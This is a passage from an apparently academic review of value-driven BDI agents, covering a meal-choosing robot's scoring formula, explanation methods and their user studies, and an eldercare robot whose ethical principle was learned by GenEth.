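A goal-plan tree sets out what the robot can do. The top goal is for the user to eat, and the only plan for it has three sub-goals: choose a meal, prepare it and consume it. The robot can offer toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop within walking distance, or pizza from a cheaper multinational (the "evil" pizza, in the paper's terms). The designers attach numbers to the steps to show how much each one raises or lowers a value. Choosing pizza adds 20 to desire, for instance, walking to the local shop adds 4 to health, and eating the pizza takes 5 off health. The steps add up as follows:

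| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Local pizza, on foot | +20 | −1 | −20 | +10 |
| Local pizza, by car | +20 | −5 | −20 | +7 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

### Value states, decay and salience

Each value v has a target, T(v), as well as its value state, S(v). The state decays over time if the user does nothing to promote the value. Cranefield and colleagues leave the rate of decay open. The current importance of the value is

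CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

where sal(v, g) is its salience, a number the designer supplies for how relevant the value is to goal g, and f converts the shortfall into a degree of urgency. This way of calculating importance goes back to a 2013 model by Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum, who simulated smoking in public places. Their agents had drives, representing internal needs, and used values to decide which drive to satisfy first.

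For f, Cranefield and colleagues square the shortfall, and count it as zero once the state has reached the target. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

Σ sal(v, g) × max(T(v) − S(v), 0)²

where the sum covers all the values and S(v) is the state after the meal.

Squaring the shortfalls gives the most weight to the largest ones. If health is at 50 and its target is 100, a gain of 10 lowers the squared shortfall by 900, from 2,500 to 1,600. If health is already at 80, the same gain lowers it by only 300, and gains above the target make no difference.

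Decay lets the agent alternate between meals without anyone changing its weights. Suppose the woman who likes beef stew has health and pleasure both at 80, with targets of 100 and equal salience. Soup adds 10 to health, while stew adds 20 to pleasure and takes 5 off health. Soup scores 10² + 20² = 500 and stew scores 25² + 0² = 625, so she gets soup. By the next evening both values have decayed by 5, leaving health at 85 and pleasure at 75. Soup then scores 5² + 25² = 650 and stew scores 20² + 5² = 425, so she gets stew.

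Cranefield and colleagues also require that two conflicting values can't be important at the same time, to fit Schwartz's circle. The formula doesn't enforce this. If someone neglects two opposed values, both shortfalls grow, and both values can become important unless the designer adjusts the saliences and effects to prevent it. It isn't obvious that a designer should, since a person who has neglected both her career and her friends may well feel the lack of both.

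### Solving the whole tree at once

An agent that decided one step at a time would do badly with this tree. When choosing a meal, it would see only the numbers for desire, which are highest for pizza, and it would discover the pizza's effects on money and health only after committing to it. The agent also needs to look ahead because it has to add up all the effects on health before it can square the shortfall.

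The program therefore translates the tree into a constraint problem, a set of variables and conditions that standard software can solve:

1. Each goal gets one variable per plan, which is 1 if the agent chooses that plan and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of them must be 1.
2. The effect of a goal equals the effect of the chosen plan, and the effect of a plan is the sum of the effects of its sub-goals.
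3. Further conditions keep the steps consistent, so that an agent that has chosen pizza can't go on to make toast.
4. The solver finds the choices with the lowest score, and the BDI program carries them out.

The programming language needs no changes, but nobody can add plans while the agent is running. If the chosen course of action fails, the solver's choices don't constrain the recovery plan, so values guide the second attempt only if the programmer has the agent call the solver again.

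The robot can walk to the local shop only if the weather is good, which has a probability of 50 percent, and it finds out after it has chosen the meal. The program averages the two journeys, which gives an expected change of −5 + 0.5 × 4 = −3 in health and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 in sustainability, so local pizza changes the four states by (20, −3, −20, 8.5).

Averaging before squaring hides risk. If a dish is equally likely to raise health by 40 or lower it by 40, the average change is zero. From a state of 50, the rule therefore gives health a score of 2,500, as if the dish had no effect. The two possible outcomes would score 100 and 8,100, an average of 4,100. The difference is trivial for a walk in the rain, but it could matter a lot for a dish that might contain an allergen.

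The full problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took 0.23 seconds on average. That is fast enough for ordering dinner, but this tree has only four meals. Ten independent choices with three plans each would allow 59,049 combinations, and Cranefield and colleagues leave scaling to future work.

### An error in the published example

To illustrate the rule, Cranefield and colleagues describe a user whose targets are all 100 and whose value states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. All four values have equal salience. They report that the best choice is local pizza. Applying their formula to these numbers by hand gives a different answer:

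| Option | Shortfall in desire | In health | In wealth | In sustainability | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 0 | 40 | 27 | 65 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 0 | 60 | 21 | 60 | 7,641 |
| No meal | 0 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 9,300 |
| Local pizza | 0 | 53 | 40 | 71.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | 0 | 55 | 30 | 85 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal scores highest by a wide margin, and local pizza scores slightly worse than serving nothing. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza gets no credit for being what the user most wants. Raising the salience of desire by any amount would not change the ranking.

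The most likely explanation may be that the paper lists the four states in the wrong order. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four values, only one makes local pizza win: 20 for desire, 80 for health, 110 for wealth and 50 for sustainability. The pizza then scores 5,951 and the frozen meal 6,225. This order would also describe a more plausible user, a fairly healthy person with money to spare who hasn't had a meal they liked for some time. But the paper contains no direct evidence of this mistake, and the program may have differed from the printed formula in some other way.

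Cranefield and colleagues report three further choices. They are right that the assistant chooses the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else. The third choice is doubtful. They say the assistant chooses the multinational's pizza, because it costs less, if wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter. That pizza is cheaper than local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still and better for health. The assistant can choose the multinational's pizza only if desire is important enough to outweigh both advantages, a condition they don't mention.

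The proceedings entry for *No Pizza for You* shows no correction, and there seems to be no separate erratum. The mistake is in the example and doesn't undermine the method, but it shows that transparency gives little protection when nobody checks the arithmetic. Every number needed to find the error is in print, and checking takes a few minutes with a calculator. A user who simply received the pizza, however, would have no reason to suspect an error. Anyone deploying such a system could have a second program score every option independently, include "do nothing" among the options, and label the inputs by name instead of by position.

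### Trading one value against another

A surplus in one value can't make up for a shortfall in another, because the formula counts anything above the target as zero. Values below their targets can still offset each other, though. If the frozen meals ran out, the robot would serve toast, which Cranefield and colleagues describe as highly unhealthy and which would lower the user's health from 50 to 40. It would choose toast because sustainability would rise from 20 to 40, a reason few families would accept from a human carer.

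One alternative is threshold comparison, which accepts any option that keeps every value above a minimum. A minimum of 45 for health would rule out the toast. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, considered this method for simulated agents but decided to weigh the values instead, because thresholds don't determine a choice when several options pass. A meal robot could first remove the dishes that fall below a minimum, then choose among the rest by weighing the values.

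Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2018), in *Simulations with Values*, let the most urgent value act as a filter. They picture each of Schwartz's ten values as a water tank that drains by five units at every step. An agent finds the tank that most needs filling, keeps only the actions that promote that value, and then uses its goals and norms to choose among them. In the meal example, sustainability is the most urgent value if all the thresholds are equal. The filter removes only the multinational's pizza, so health has no influence until the later stage. (This paper seems to contain a slip too. Its priority score is high for an empty tank, but the printed selection formula picks the lowest score, which would send the agent to the value that needs the least attention. The surrounding text makes clear that the opposite is meant.)

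Heidari and colleagues doubt that values explicitly guide small decisions. They think people consider their values when making large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, and rely on goals and norms from day to day. Cranefield and colleagues partly agree, but argue that people choose those goals and norms in light of their values. If so, a meal assistant might do better to consider its user's values once, when helping her choose a diet, and then help her follow it, than to weigh four values at every dinner.

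### Where the numbers come from

The goal-plan tree contains eighteen effects on values, and the robot also needs targets, starting states, saliences, a decay rate and a probability for the weather. In the published example, the designers chose all of these numbers for illustration. Doubling the scale for sustainability would make its squared shortfalls count four times as much, unless the designers reduced its salience to compensate.

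The value states would also be hard to keep accurate. If the woman has lunch with her daughter, the robot won't record the change in her health or pleasure. After a few such lunches, it could be responding to needs she no longer has.

Some newer systems obtain such numbers from a language model. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent that acts on its own values in a simulated home. A language model proposes and criticises sub-goals, and a conventional planner then works out the actions. A language model also scores how much each action has contributed to each value, and the evaluation multiplies each score by the weight the agent gives that value. Repeating a similar action scores lower each time, which stops the agent from cleaning the same table over and over.

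ValuePlanner achieved a total value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best rival. However, when the evaluators inferred each agent's priorities from its behaviour, ValuePlanner's were no easier to recognise than its rivals'. It scored 0.80 on a measure of agreement, and the rivals scored 0.75 to 0.81. In one check of the automatic scoring, 13 people compared pairs of behaviour records, and their judgements agreed well with the language model's.

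Zhang and colleagues also left tradition, power and universalism out of their list of values for the home. They judged that tradition has no natural role in the daily life of a single agent there. An assistant built on their list could not represent the custom of eating stew on Fridays.

BDI researchers increasingly use machine learning in other parts of planning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, identifies 62 works that use it to generate, select or improve plans. Designers who used learning might not have to make up eighteen numbers, but people could no longer check the result with simple arithmetic.

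### Other ways to choose a plan

Several rival methods need fewer or simpler numbers. The model by Cranefield and colleagues resembles the one in *Preference-based reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2016), which lets users attach preferences to a goal-plan tree. The user of a travel agent might name a favourite airline, for example, and the agent will book it if possible. This preference is easy to specify, but the agent can't use it to choose a hotel. The main reason Cranefield and colleagues give for using values is that they apply to both airlines and hotels.

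The simplest numerical method gives each plan a single expected utility. *What is Going on* (Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bob, a security manager who must decide whether to share his company's data with Alice, a manager at another firm. He can give her full access, ask for a certificate or refuse. These plans have expected utilities of 0.021, 0.12 and 0.02, so he asks for the certificate. The method handles uncertainty directly, but the 0.12 doesn't show how much comes from security and how much from the benefits of working together.

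In *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, Nunes and Luck (2014) represent considerations such as saving time as separate softgoals, which a plan can serve to a greater or lesser degree but never finally achieve. In their example, a researcher seeking money for a conference gives weights of 0.6 to saving time, 0.1 to avoiding work and 0.3 to saving money. Applying to his department has a 90 percent chance of contributing 1.0 to saving time and a 10 percent chance of contributing 0.6, so its expected contribution is 0.96. The agent picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of expected contributions.

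This is faster than solving the whole tree because the agent compares only the plans for its current goal. To score a plan that has sub-goals, it averages over all the ways of achieving each sub-goal. This average can be misleading. In the meal example, local pizza adds 8.5 to sustainability and pizza from the multinational subtracts 5, so "pizza" would score +1.75 even for a user who would only buy from the local shop. The weights also stay fixed until somebody changes them, so the agent wouldn't take into account that the user had eaten soup all week.

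Conditional preferences can be stated without numerical scores. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, point out that translating people's preferences into utilities is difficult, and that people more naturally say things like "if I'm going somewhere close, I prefer to drive, but if it's far away, I prefer to fly". Such statements apply when everything else is equal. A CP-net is a diagram that records which preferences depend on which others. The woman could tell her assistant that she prefers stew on Friday if she had soup on Thursday.

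A condition may refer to something the agent hasn't decided yet. For example, a user may be happy to travel only if the agent can pay online, but the agent hasn't reached the payment step when it considers the trip. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues solve this by working out in advance which sub-goals each plan will certainly or possibly lead to, and then rewriting the agent's script with its plans in the preferred order. The finished agent reacts quickly because it doesn't have to weigh the plans against each other. In *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers address goals that are still partly unspecified when the agent adopts them. The drawback of purely ranked preferences is that they don't include amounts. The assistant could record that its user prefers stew, but not how much extra salt she would accept to get it.

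### Adding norms to values

The meal robot weighs everything, so it doesn't handle rules separately. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026) add norms to a BDI agent so that it can obey them, change its plans because of them, or knowingly break them. They argue that agents should sometimes be able to break norms, as people did when they left home during the COVID lockdowns because they felt they needed to see their families. Two of the four researchers also worked on the meal robot.

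In their example, an agent can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train to work. Train passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The designer turns this norm into a small goal-plan tree with three plans: travel without a ticket, buy one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. The designer links this tree to the train journey at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. For a prohibition, the designer puts the forbidden act inside the plan for breaking the norm. If the woman observed a rule against meat on Fridays in Lent, her assistant could order the stew only through a plan marked as a violation.

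The designer labels each plan with valuings, which are short reasons for or against it, such as "fast" or "high cost", instead of adding numbers to value states. A separate rule ranks the plans by their labels. In the example, the agent prefers faster options and uses cost to decide between options of equal speed. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so the train and the car count as equally fast.

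The ranking still depends partly on numbers. Winikoff and colleagues set the ticket at 1, the expected fine at 1.5, driving at 2 and sharing a ride at 3. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it regards spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys one. A factor of 2 raises the ticket to 2, which is more than the expected fine, so the agent travels without one. If driving becomes cheaper than both the ticket and the fine, the agent drives. Without the norm, it would have treated the train as free.

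The ranking rule also builds in a trade-off. It puts speed first, so no saving can make up for a slower journey. Even when the agent values sustainability, it ranks walking last, although walking is free and sustainable. The plan for breaking the norm is also labelled "reputation loss", but the printed ranking rule covers only speed, sustainability and cost, so under that rule the label has no effect on whether the agent dodges fares.

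*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent carries out a plan only if it can prove that its norms permit the plan. A meal robot probably needs both strict norms and norms that it can weigh against other goals. It should never weigh a severe nut allergy against the price of dinner, but its user may well want to break a custom on her birthday. If she would have to pay a fine or answer to her priest, the robot should also ask her before it breaks a norm on her behalf.

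### Tests against human behaviour

Winikoff and colleagues tested their agent on variations of the train example, and in each case it obeyed the norm, broke it or changed its plan as intended. They also showed that a programmer can add exemptions for children, discount tickets or rules about working from home with small, local changes to the code, which is public. They haven't yet built a larger system, and the examples can't show whether commuters would endorse the agent's choices.

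Mercuur and colleagues compared simulated agents with human data in a very different setting, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The human data came from five studies with 5,950 demands and replies in all. People playing their first round demanded 562 out of 1,000 on average, and the other player accepted 81 percent of the time. Agents that cared only about money matched such data less often than a mixed population, in which some agents weighed wealth against fairness and others followed what they took to be the norm. But the mixed population also failed to reproduce how responders changed their behaviour over several rounds.

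That result supports using values and norms to model the average behaviour of a group. A meal assistant, however, has to suit one person, and Cranefield and colleagues report no trial with users. A useful trial would run for several weeks, because value states and decay make no difference to a single meal. Researchers would ask elderly people whether they agreed with each order, and compare the robot with a much simpler assistant that just asked them what they wanted to eat.

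## A personal assistant that explains its choices by values

A meal assistant that serves soup to a woman who asked for stew should be able to tell her why. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021) proposed that software should explain its actions as people explain theirs, by citing what it believed, what it wanted and which option it thought better. Three of the four researchers had also designed the meal assistant, and the paper uses the same kind of goal-plan tree, with labels for how each option affects what the agent cares about. Here, the software also uses the tree to answer questions of the form "why did you do X?"

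Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This expectation is part of the case for having software explain its choices as people do. It also makes such explanations likely to be easy to follow, but their accuracy depends on how the software produces them.

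### Beliefs, desires and valuings

In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2000) separates reasons from mere causes in people's explanations of behaviour. If Anne yawns because she slept badly, her lack of sleep is a cause. If she ignores Greg's arguments because she knows she is right, that is a reason, since she had it in mind when she acted and thought it a suitable ground for doing so. Knobe and Malle report that people most commonly give reasons when they explain intentional behaviour.

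Malle distinguishes three kinds of reasons. If Anne waters her plants because she wants them to thrive, her reason is a desire, which events can fulfil. If she doesn't bring a gift because she thinks Ben will bring it, her reason is a belief, which can be true or false. If she applauds some musicians because she liked how they played, her reason is a valuing, which nothing could fulfil or prove false.

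A valuing, unlike a value such as health, concerns one particular option, such as the woman's soup. It may come from one of her values, but she can also simply like the soup. The software represents a valuing as a comparison in which the agent preferred one option to the others, usually because it was better in some respect. This differs slightly from Malle's examples, in which people like a thing without comparing it with anything.

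Malle also distinguishes a person's reasons from the history behind them. "Jarron gave in because he is good-natured" explains what Jarron did, but he didn't think "I am good-natured, therefore I should give in". Similarly, an agent may buy expensive coffee because a programmer ranked quality above price. In Malle's scheme, the programmer's ranking is history, and the agent's reason is that the coffee was better. An assistant that gives only its own reasons therefore leaves out who set its priorities, which its user may well want to know.

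### How the software builds an explanation

Jo is an academic visiting another university, and he needs coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes poor coffee. His colleague Ann has a better machine in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells the best coffee.

| Source | Available if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Jo can get a staff card | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is there | Good | None |
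| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

The distance to each option depends on where Jo starts. He cares most about getting real coffee, then about saving money, then about distance. His choice between the office and the shop can depend on how much money he has and how far he would have to walk.

Suppose Jo buys coffee at the shop and someone asks why. The program goes through the parts of the tree that could have influenced the action and collects several kinds of reason:

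1. It lists the conditions that made the action possible. Jo had money.
2. At each choice, it lists the conditions that ruled out other options. If Ann was away, her machine was unavailable.
3. For each option that was available but not chosen, it adds a valuing. Jo preferred the shop to that option.
4. It looks for later steps that needed this one. Jo went to the shop because he had to be there to buy the coffee.
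5. It adds the goal. It uses "I wanted coffee from the shop" rather than "I wanted coffee", because the more general goal wouldn't explain where he went.
6. If Jo tried another option first and it failed, the program reports the attempt instead of comparing that option with the one he chose.

If Ann is out and the other two options are available, the beliefs and valuings give an explanation like "I went to the shop because I had money, Ann was out, and I prefer the shop to the kitchen." If all three options are available, the explanation is "I went to the shop because I had money, and I prefer it to both the kitchen and Ann's office."

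The difference matters to anyone trying to predict what Jo will do tomorrow. Only the second explanation shows whether he would have chosen Ann's coffee if she had been in, at least for similar circumstances. If he had walked to Ann's office and found that she had just left for a meeting, the program would report that he tried to get coffee there and failed.

A second procedure turns these reasons into English explanations of the preferences. If quality matters most, the explanation can be that the shop has the best coffee. If Jo chose the kitchen although quality usually comes first, it can be that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. The sentences are clumsy, but the method is fast because the time needed to find the reasons grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

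### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the choice, and plausible if it sounds like a good reason. An explanation is often both, but an agent can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. Malle applies a similar test to people. If Anne applauded only because everyone around her did, without being aware of their influence, he would call their applause a cause of her behaviour, not her reason for it.

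The explanations of Jo's coffee are largely faithful because the program takes them from the same tree it used to make the choice. If the tree contains no condition about the weather, the explanation can't mention rain. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari likewise see an advantage for BDI agents over opaque learned policies, since an explanation can refer to the agent's explicit alternatives and conditions.

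A language model that picks the shop and then writes a paragraph about its reasons offers no such guarantee. It may describe the cause correctly, but it could write an equally convincing paragraph if something else, such as the order of the options in the prompt, had caused the choice. Having the model write its reasons first doesn't fully solve the problem, because its answer may not depend on them. The same doubt applies to the reasoning traces that some triage systems produce. A designer could still use a language model to improve the program's clumsy English if a separate check confirmed that it hadn't added any reasons.

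The weak point in reading reasons off a tree is the step that explains a preference. That step is faithful only if the agent ranked the options by the attributes the program has to work with, which here are quality, cost and distance. If a designer ranked the kitchen above the shop out of loyalty to the university, the program might still report that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

A faithful explanation can also be one-sided. In one published example, quality and price matter equally, distance matters less, and Jo starts out near the shop. The program explains that the shop beats the alternatives on quality and distance, but it omits price, the only factor against the shop.

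### Which explanations people preferred

Two surveys tested whether people like explanations of this kind. The first recruited 109 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about Jo, learned which coffee he got, and ranked five explanations. One group read that he had used Ann's machine when he had no money:

| Type of explanation | What it told them |
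|---|---|
| Valuings and beliefs | It was the best coffee available, and he had no money |
| Abstract valuing | It was the best coffee available |
| Concrete valuings | It was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | He had no money, and Ann was in her room |
| Goal and belief | He wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room |

Overall, people preferred two explanations, the concrete valuings and the combination of valuings and beliefs. The abstract valuing came last except among people who read that Jo had gone to the shop, for whom it was a good explanation. Winikoff and colleagues conclude that valuings help but aren't sufficient alone, because two of the three groups preferred the combination to the concrete valuings. The evidence that valuings aren't sufficient is weak, since the difference between those two explanations wasn't statistically significant in any group.

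The group in the table gave its best average ranking to the concrete valuings. But Jo had no money, so he couldn't have bought coffee at the shop at any price. Under the algorithm's rules, a reason for his choice is therefore his lack of money, not the comparison with the shop's price. The combined explanation, which mentioned the money, ranked close behind. Still, people ranking explanations can evidently favor one that is plausible but not faithful.

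Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested the components separately with 74 people, whom they recruited through business school lectures, emails to students and social media. The participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that had just bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. SAM's full explanation had four components:

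- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but there was money for the bus.
- **A valuing:** the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **A link:** the user needed a ticket to catch the bus.
- **A desire:** SAM wanted the user to be able to catch it.

People most often preferred the explanation with only the beliefs and the valuing. The full explanation and the valuing alone came next and did not differ significantly. Beliefs alone, and beliefs with a desire, came last. The shortest explanations weren't the most popular, which counts against earlier systems that gave a single belief or goal.

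Winikoff and Sidorenko estimate that including a valuing raised the odds that people would prefer an explanation by 1,002 percent, or about elevenfold. Beliefs raised the odds by 127 percent and desires by 72 percent, while links lowered them by 69 percent. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

The elevenfold figure may be too high. Two of the explanations are the same except that one adds the valuing to the beliefs. By the study's estimates for whole explanations, the odds of preferring that one are about 4.7 times as high. The two calculations should agree, since there are five explanations and four components. Valuings have the largest effect whichever figure is used.

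People probably liked the valuings because they explain SAM's choice and reveal what it assumed about the user. Money on a bus card makes a bus journey possible, but it doesn't explain why SAM chose the bus for someone who usually walks. If she walks home for the exercise, the valuing would let her see at once that SAM had misjudged her priorities.

Neither survey tested whether people would catch such a mistake. Participants judged explanations of behaviour they had only read about, and they made no decisions with the software. In the second survey, they also reported whether they trusted SAM because it could explain itself, and their answers correlated moderately (0.46) with their general trust in technology. But everyone saw explanations, so the survey couldn't show whether explanations increased trust or whether people trusted SAM when they should.

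### Why X rather than Y?

People who ask "why did you take the bus?" often mean "why the bus and not the bicycle?" *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the coffee algorithm to such questions. The program finds the point in the tree where the two courses of action separate and drops the reasons that apply to both.

Suppose an agent used its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen instead of borrowing a colleague's. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a card, the answer includes only two of those parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of such contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same even as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

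Davies and Esfandiari answer the same kind of question from a log of the agent's activity. In their example, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Their program finds the plan for fetching a beer, compares its conditions with those of the plan the robot followed, and searches the log for the last event that ruled out fetching, which was the robot finding the fridge empty. The comparison covers goals and beliefs but not valuings, so it works better when something blocked the alternative than when the robot could have done either.

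Winikoff also ran the comparison that the SAM survey lacked, giving one group of participants full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Winikoff analysed 104 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones.

| Explanation | Median trust in pancake robot (out of 5) | Median trust in drone (out of 5) |
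|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

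People preferred the contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. A system can avoid this problem by asking users which alternative they had in mind.

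Lower trust isn't always a bad result. Winikoff mentions a study by Kaptein and colleagues of a health-support system for children with diabetes. Users who received explanations were less likely to follow its recommendations. An explanation gives people something to disagree with, and sometimes they are right to disagree. Winikoff's systems were trustworthy, so more trust counted as success. By that measure, a persuasive but false explanation could have scored just as well as a true one. To test whether explanations help people place their trust correctly, researchers would have to include cases where the system is wrong, such as SAM buying a bus ticket for someone who wanted to walk.

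## An eldercare robot driven by a ranking of duties

SAM could show its user that it had put speed first, but not whether it should have. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think ethicists should settle such priorities before anyone switches the machine on. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies this idea in a simulation and in a Nao, a small humanoid robot that looks after an elderly person.

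The robot has six possible actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medicine and bring it to her, engage her if she hasn't moved for a while, warn her that it will tell an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waits for tasks.

The robot's values are prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Such a duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a given case. The robot has seven: to honour its commitments, to stay ready for work, to minimise harm to the patient, to do her good, to avoid leaving her without interaction, to respect her autonomy, and to prevent her from staying immobile for too long. Defenders of Ross's approach never gave a general rule for which duty takes priority, and held that the answer is intuitively obvious in each case. The Andersons plan to collect these answers and have a program derive a general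 rule from them.

### From perceptions to rows of integers

The robot chooses an action in three steps:

1. It reduces its sensor data and the overseer's instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time" and "refused medication".
2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into a row of seven integers for each action, one per duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty (1 for some, 2 for much), a negative number means that it violates the duty, and 0 means neither.
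3. The robot sorts the rows with a rule called a principle, and does whatever comes first.

It repeats this about ten times a second, so it can change course soon after the patient does. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, print the rows for a patient who has just refused her medicine, when the robot has a full battery. Every action scores 0 on interaction and on preventing immobility, so only the other five duties appear here:

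| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two actions, the robot subtracts one row from the other. Warning minus notifying gives 1 for autonomy and 0 for every other duty, so warning is clearly better. Warning minus seeking a task gives (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0), with the seven duties in the order given earlier. This comparison is harder because warning prevents more harm but does less good and intrudes more on the patient.

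The principle resolves such conflicts with ten clauses, each a list of seven lower bounds, one per duty. An action beats another if its differences reach all seven bounds in at least one clause. The clause that applies here is (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0). A bound of −4 imposes no condition, because no difference can be lower. The clause therefore favours an action that is at least one degree better at preventing harm, provided it is no more than one degree worse on commitments, no more than two degrees worse at doing good, and no worse at preventing immobility. Warning meets these conditions and also beats the other four actions, so the robot warns the patient.

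The robot can use the same clause to explain its choice. Asked why it didn't charge instead, it could answer that preventing harm outweighs staying ready, even with some loss of autonomy. It would not mention doing good, because the two actions are equal on that duty. Winikoff's contrastive explanations similarly leave out reasons that two options share.

A different situation changes the rows of the matrix but not the principle. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show a matrix in which reminding scores 1 on commitments while every other action scores −1. The robot then reminds the patient, although this lowers its readiness. Liao and colleagues also consider a faulty robot whose sensors report both a low battery and a full one. They add rules that let the robot use a sign of battery abnormality to conclude that the charge is actually low. Charging now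 scores 2 for readiness, but warning still ranks highest.

Much of the ethical judgement is built into the table before any sorting begins. The project's ethicist supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its numbers, including the judgement that notifying an overseer intrudes twice as much as threatening to do so. The table rates warning the patient as preventing as much harm as notifying the overseer. That seems right for a patient who takes warnings seriously, but for one who doesn't, the robot depends on a further perception, "ignored warning".

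### How GenEth learns a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives the clauses from ethicists' verdicts. The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit positive and negative examples. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, says which ethically relevant features each action has and to what degree, and says which action is better. The program subtracts the worse action's feature degrees from the better action's to get a positive example, and reverses the subtraction to get a negative one.

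In their illustration, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control would be wrong because it would override the driver and gain nothing. The positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative example is (0, 0, −2), where the three numbers correspond, in order, to the duties of preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

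GenEth starts with the most permissive bounds, here (−2, −2, −2), which both examples satisfy. It then raises the bounds until the negative example fails. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough, so after one case the principle is that an action is preferred if it is at most one degree worse on autonomy.

The next driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason. This time the ethicist says the car should take control, which gives a positive example of (0, 2, −2) and a negative one of (0, −2, 2). GenEth's process doesn't reach a single set of bounds that covers both positive examples and neither negative one, so GenEth adds a clause. An action is now preferred if it is no more than one degree worse on either lane-keeping or autonomy, or if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping.

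When the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases that look identical, GenEth treats this as a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that the description misses, so the ethicist has to name a new feature or use a wider range of degrees. The list of duties therefore grows out of the cases, and nobody has to decide on it in advance.

The finished principle is consistent with every verdict it was learned from, and makes no more distinctions than those verdicts require. This lets it cover new cases, but can also make it far too general. The six published driving cases produce five clauses. One is satisfied by any action that is at least one degree better at staying in lane, and another by any action that is at least one degree better at preventing harm to people. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. Each action is then preferable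 to the other, swerving under the harm clause and staying under the lane clause. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a tie, so the car would have no ethical reason to swerve.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a driving assistant might face, and that more cases would refine the principle. A seventh case with a pedestrian would remove this tie. GenEth can suggest what type of case to add next, but an ethicist still has to recognise that something is missing.

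### When to report a refused medicine

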